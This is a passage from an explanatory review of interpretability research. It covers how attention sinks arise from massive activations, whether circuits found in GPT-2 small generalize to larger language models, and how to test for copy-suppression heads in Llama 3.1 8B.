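Which tokens matter does not vary consistently with model size. Llama 2 13B resembles GPT-2, but Llama 2 7B and 70B do not. Phi-2, with fewer than 3 billion parameters, resembles Llama 2 70B. A researcher who generalized from the role of periods in GPT-2 would have been right about Llama 2 13B but wrong about the smaller Llama 2 7B.

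### How a massive activation becomes a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations produce sinks in Llama and Qwen models. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same calculation to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies strongly, and the MLP writes huge values into a few dimensions. More than 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary trigger these values when they come first, but rarely elsewhere. Periods and line breaks can also trigger them later in a text, because early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

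The residual stream carries the huge values through the middle layers. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. In a vector with huge values, this makes all the other values tiny, so the result is nearly the same whichever token it came from. Its key is therefore almost constant, and heads can learn to attend to it whenever no other token is useful.

This mechanism suggests that a period with massive activations would be a poor place to store information about a sentence, because later heads would read nearly the same vector from it in every text. GPT-2's periods don't have massive activations, so they can still store this information. Where massive activations occur might explain some of the differences in how models use punctuation, but researchers have not tested this in the DeepSeek and Gemma models from the RuleTaker study.

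### Changing sinks without changing size

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
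| Different normalization, including of queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| A learned gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| More attention layers instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Massive activations and attention sinks can occur separately. Changing the normalization almost eliminates massive activations, but the sinks remain. Training only on late positions makes the largest activation ten times larger but reduces the sink rate to 13%. Neither change makes the model's predictions noticeably worse.

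The gate can reduce a head's output directly, which gives the model another way to switch the head off. Sinks mostly disappear when each head or channel has its own gate that responds to the current text, which suggests that sinks have much the same function in ordinary models. Doubling the training text raised the sink rate by 17 points, so comparisons between model sizes also need to account for how much training each model had.

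The result for late positions is hard to reconcile with the idea that models need sinks to prevent over-mixing in long texts. A model trained only on predictions with at least 1,000 tokens of context should need sinks most, but it has relatively few. In another version, trained on positions 2,048 to 4,096, the sink rate was only 1.2%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. They also found almost the same sink rate with maximum lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens, whereas Barbero and colleagues found that it rose with length. The two teams' models differed greatly in size and amount of training text, so both results could be correct. Even so, sinks cannot be the only protection against over-mixing.

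Results from very small models can also fail to carry over to larger ones. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite an earlier study of a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Gating did not have this effect in their own models, which have about 1 million parameters, but changing only the training objective removed most of the attention sink.

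Some of the newest large models have such gates built in. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a recurrent mechanism in the other 69. So the upward trend in Llama 3.1 may not apply to Kimi K3, despite its size.

### From GPT-2's tokens to those of a larger model

If GPT-2 small stores a sentence's content at its period, it is reasonable to look for similar storage in a larger model, starting with tokens near the end of each clause. The results for DeepSeek and Pythia-1.4B support starting there, but they do not support assuming that a larger model will store the content at the period or keep it there for as many layers as GPT-2 small does. If the content is not found at the period, the same process could still occur at another token.

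A fair test would use the same task and the same fine-tuning, if any, on models of several sizes from one family. Researchers would replace activations with those from a second prompt rather than with zeros, and leave the first token unchanged so that the model keeps its attention sink and massive activations. They would also patch ordinary words at similar positions, since any token near the end of a sentence can attend to most of it. If the period carries no more information than the word before it, the finding is about position rather than punctuation.

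Like GPT-2, a larger transformer with ordinary attention and no gates will very probably have heads that use the first token as a sink, because researchers have found such heads in models from 120 million to 405 billion parameters. The number of these heads, and whether periods also act as sinks, depend on design and training, so researchers have to measure both in the larger model. A period that receives a lot of attention may still store no information about its sentence.

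## The argument from a small model to a larger one

Researchers who expect a circuit from GPT-2 small to exist in a model they have not examined are relying on an inference that few of them spell out. As Trott notes, the field has no coherent set of principles for deciding which findings should generalize. The inference needs four premises:

1. Both models show the behaviour that the circuit explains.
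2. Similar training data and the same objective push both models towards the same solution.
3. The larger model's extra capacity does not make a different solution better.
4. If the two mechanisms differed, the available methods would reveal it.

The premise about methods matters because much of the case for transfer consists of matches that researchers have found in other models. A match is weak evidence if the test would have produced one even if the models did not share the circuit.

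### Shared behaviour

The premise about behaviour is the easiest to test, and if it is false, the inference fails. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model could not match answers to their letters, so it had no working circuit for this task to compare with the 70-billion-parameter model's.

When both models succeed at a task, their mistakes on similar prompts are more informative than their scores. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small wrongly predicts years after 1732. If a larger model predicts earlier years, researchers can conclude, without examining its internals, that it does something GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit does not. The same mistake in both models would be only weak evidence of a shared circuit, since other mechanisms could also produce it.

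### A growing list of skills

A theory of scaling laws gives the most exact form of the idea that training leads models of different sizes to the same solutions. As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of parameters, yet some individual abilities appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain both facts by assuming that knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or an algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not. In this theory, models learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger model learns the same quanta as a smaller one and then more.

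They assume that the share of tokens that need the quantum at position k in the list is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If learning a quantum lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a, a model that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of about

L(n) = a + c · n^−α

where c is another constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the smooth scaling law follows.

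Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in the Pythia models, leaving out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. At this value, a model 65 times as large as GPT-2 small (roughly the size of Llama 3.1 8B) would have learned 65 times as many quanta, but the part of the loss that scaling can remove would fall by only 29%. The small model would have learned a tiny fraction of the list, but the larger model would also have learned everything in that fraction, which would be the ideal case for extrapolating from GPT-2 small.

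The theory works well on an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built to fit it. The task has 500 subtasks, some of which come up far more often than others. In each, the network has to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. Networks learned each subtask suddenly once they had enough parameters or data, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting values influenced which subtasks a network learned.

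The evidence from language models is weaker. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but they also call the assumption that everything models learn is discrete probably their riskiest. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped them by how the loss on each would respond to changes in the model's weights. Many groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank at an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with a predicted −1.08.

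*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* looked for quanta only in the smallest model because the method takes a lot of compute, so the experiment cannot show whether the same quanta recur in larger ones. The paper acknowledges that scaling might completely change what networks learn instead of adding to it. Even a perfect fit to the loss would not show that small and large models share circuits, because the loss formula depends only on whether a model has a skill, not on which algorithm it uses. The Clock and Pizza networks, for instance, solve modular addition with different algorithms.

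Other researchers criticize the theory on different grounds. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory typically treats skills as independent, although some may build on others, and that the quanta that researchers discover often do not correspond to interpretable skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) accepts discrete units but reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) instead attributes the scaling law to the way models pack many features into few dimensions.

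*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers the criticism most relevant to transfer. Its model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so a small model might have only a rough version of a mechanism that a larger one develops fully. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations also fit poorly with the idea that larger models simply add mechanisms to those of smaller ones, because induction heads persisted in larger Pythia models while their separate contribution to few-shot accuracy shrank.

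### Convergence between strong models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a different reason to expect shared solutions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence. First, the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations can support them all. Second, if there is one best representation, larger models are more likely to find it. Third, deep networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with model size.

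To test the hypothesis, they gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of model placed the same items close together. For each item, they found the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculated

overlap = average over all items of (neighbours that the two models share) / k

Better language models had more overlap with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, that means the two models share 1.6 of them on average. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 with 1,024 items. The agreement is far above chance, but most neighbours still differ, and Huh and colleagues leave open how much of that difference is due to noise.

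*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some evidence for convergence came from the way researchers measure similarity. Many measures give higher scores to wider models even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. There are 144 pairs of layers to compare between two 12-layer models and 1,024 between two 32-layer models, so comparing deeper models is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

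To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images and captions no longer matched, and repeated the whole search many times. They took the score τ that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time and calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with any negative result set to 0. In an invented example, an observed score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

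Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities between all items at once. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more on which items are neighbours, but most of the evidence that their overall geometry converges disappears.

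Later papers dispute how to read this contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes a collapse in neighbour overlap on larger test sets at least partly to using a fixed number of neighbours, so the comparison covers shorter distances as items are added.

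Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives little support for extrapolating from GPT-2 small, because it predicts that strong models resemble one another. Among the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while weaker ones varied more. They also think it reasonable to suppose that a model with 1 million parameters detects a dog quite differently from one with 1 billion. Trott similarly suggests that, if the hypothesis is right, larger and better language models might converge on more similar mechanisms. That would justify generalizing from one large model to another. The quantization model also predicts shared solutions, but it implies that a large model has all of a small model's skills, which would make the small model a better guide to the large one.

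Similar representations also don't guarantee similar circuits. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. It concludes that much of the similarity comes from shared design, and that the models represent their inputs similarly but reason differently. The exact scores may be unreliable because of the distortions that Gröger and colleagues describe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, and that researchers may also need to analyze the tasks in which the models use that structure.

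A narrower version of the premise is easier to defend. Trott suggests looking for mechanisms whose function is defined in terms of tokens, not human concepts, and that are clearly connected to next-token prediction. Induction heads meet both conditions, since a repeated sequence helps predict what comes next at any model size. But this argument covers only simple mechanisms, and it doesn't show that they are still the best available in larger models.

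### Extra capacity and the choice of tasks

A larger model can learn solutions that a smaller one is too small to learn. It may not use them if, as Huh and colleagues argue, larger models still favour simple solutions. But a simple solution can still need more layers than the small model has. For example, additional S-inhibition heads might help a deeper model with the coloured-objects task.

Most comparisons use tasks on which a better method would hardly improve performance. On indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small already prefers the right name almost every time, so a larger model has little to gain from a different method. If the two models share a circuit, that may reflect the choice of task more than how larger models work in general.

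Suppose a larger model can do 1,000 tasks of interest and a small one can do 50 of them. Researchers compare the models on those 50 and find the same mechanism in 40. The match rate is 80%, but the matches cover only 4% of the larger model's tasks, and the 950 untested tasks are the ones that required more capacity. The 80% may also be too high if researchers tend to publish the tasks on which they found a clear circuit.

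Tasks that the small model does badly but above chance, such as the coloured-objects task in GPT-2 Medium, would test the premise better. If a larger GPT-2 model does much better, researchers could check whether it uses an improved version of the same circuit or a different one. Finding the same circuit would be stronger evidence of transfer than another match on IOI, because the small model's circuit left more room for improvement.

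### How much a match is worth

Whether the methods would reveal a difference is a question about probabilities. For any test that finds a match between two models,

odds of a shared mechanism after the test = odds before × P(match if shared) / P(match if different)

Suppose two models are as likely to share a mechanism as not, and a test finds a match in 90% of cases where they do. If the test also finds a match in 60% of cases where they don't, a match raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to only 60%. If that false positive rate is 10% instead, a match raises the probability to 90%. Searching 1,024 heads for one that attends to the right name is closer to the first test, since some head will probably do so even if the models don't share the mechanism. Merullo and colleagues came closer to the second test when they correctly predicted that redirecting particular heads would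 fix errors on another task.

The same calculation applies to a mismatch, which is why researchers need to compare it with the variation between repeated searches of one model.

### Whether extrapolation is worth the trouble

Some researchers might prefer to avoid this inference because it has so many weak points. Trott considers the objection that interpretability researchers describe individual models rather than look for general laws. Trott agrees that generalization would not be a concern in that case, but thinks that the field does aim at general claims and that interpretability would be far more tractable if circuits were nearly universal.

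The case for studying each important model directly is strongest when a few models have most of the users, or when the behaviour of interest does not exist in small models. Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out an approach it called pragmatic, which puts progress on concrete problems ahead of a complete account of how a network works. On this view, a small model is a good place to develop a method even if none of its circuits appear in larger ones. However, researchers who study each model directly may have to repeat the analysis for every new one, and a reliable general result would save them much of that work.

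In 2025, OpenAI researchers used small models in another way. They trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so that each part has few connections and the circuits are easier to read. They then linked these models to ordinary ones. Here the small model serves more as a tool for studying the ordinary model than as a sample of language models, because the researchers designed it to be legible. The argument therefore depends less on the four premises and more on the link between the two models. A circuit in the sparse model explains the ordinary model only if interventions on that circuit predict what the ordinary model does.

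Automation might remove the need to extrapolate, since researchers could run a circuit search on each new model. Trott replies that a theory of generalization would explain what makes two models similar or different, which is itself a measure of progress. Trott adds that the theory would give researchers a vocabulary for describing the many results that automated searches would produce. Someone who only wants to know what one model does could accept both points and still not need the theory. Their more pressing problem is that current searches are unstable and do not explain the components they find.

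Another objection is that most developers do not release the random seeds and training snapshots needed to study generalization. Trott replies that the question is still important despite the difficulty, and that open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2 allow some progress. Trott adds that the problem is worse than the objection suggests, because developers mostly build models for particular research or commercial purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. A finding that holds in ten of them could still reflect design choices that all ten share.

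Trott's own study of previous-token heads can be criticized for choosing an easy case. The reply is that the choice was deliberate, because if generalization fails for such a simple component in such similar models, there is little hope for anything harder. Success therefore sets a lower bound on generalization. Trott thinks a better sign of progress would be a classification of models that predicts which pairs share which mechanisms, and in what respects.

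### From head 10.7 to an 8-billion-parameter model

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small performs copy suppression, which means lowering the score of an earlier word that the model is already predicting. The claim that Llama 3.1 8B "has copy-suppression heads too" is too vague to test, because a few of its 1,024 heads will probably lower the score of some repeated word. A version that could be false is:

*Llama 3.1 8B has at least one head that (a) strongly lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, (b) attends to an earlier token because the model is already predicting it, and (c) makes the model less likely to repeat that token.*

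"Strongly" also needs a threshold, which the researcher should choose before examining Llama. A reasonable threshold might be that, for at least 50% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten tokens whose logits fall most. The figure for head 10.7 is about 85%.

| Check, in order | Result that would end the test |
|---|---|
| Run the whole procedure on GPT-2 small | It misses head 10.7, so the procedure is at fault |
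| Collect passages where Llama's middle layers favour a word from earlier in the text but its final output does not | Such passages are too rare to study |
| On half of the passages, rank heads by how much they directly lower that word's logit | No head lowers it noticeably |
| Calculate from the weights what the top heads write when they attend to each token | Every head falls short of the 50% threshold |
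| Remove the predicted word's direction from the input to the head's query | The head's attention to the earlier word does not fall |
| Ablate the head on the other half of the passages | The word's logit rises no more than after ablating random heads, even allowing for self-repair |

The researcher can apply the model's output matrix to the residual stream in the middle layers to see which tokens score highest there. Searching for a head on one half of the passages and testing it on the other keeps the final test independent of the search. Otherwise, the researcher might pick a head that happened to lower the right scores only on the passages used in the search.

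The query check distinguishes copy suppression from its closest alternative, in which a head finds the earlier word by matching the token before it, as an induction head does, and then lowers that word's score. Such a head would pass the weight test and probably the ablation too, but it would not respond to the model's prediction. The same check would show which kind of suppressing head Olsson and colleagues found in their larger models. Because several query heads in Llama share keys and values, the researcher should change only the query and output of the head under test.

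If the word's logit barely rises in the last check, other heads may have compensated for the ablation, which is called self-repair. The researcher should then repeat the ablation and also ablate any heads that started to suppress the word.

If Llama passed every check, that would establish the claim for that one model. It would not show that Llama has as many of these heads as GPT-2 small, or that they play the same role in IOI. Their role differs even between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium. A claim about 8-billion-parameter models in general would require the same checks, with the same thresholds, on other model families.
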